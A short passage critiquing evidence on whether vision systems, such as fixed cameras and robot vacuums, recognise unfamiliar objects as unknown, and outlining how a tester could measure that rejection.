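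This is an anecdote about fixed cameras, and it doesn't include a count of correct reports to compare with the errors. The animals also seem more like known objects in unfamiliar views than unknown objects, since the same cameras sometimes recognized kangaroos and a large model has surely learned about cats.

Robot vacuums could supply far more evidence because so many operate in real homes, but obstacle-avoidance tests don't measure whether a vacuum rejects unfamiliar objects as unknown. A vacuum can avoid a sock by detecting a bump on the floor, even if it has no label for socks. To measure rejection, a tester would have to include objects outside the vacuum's label set, record the label it gives each object, and count the known objects it reports as unknown.
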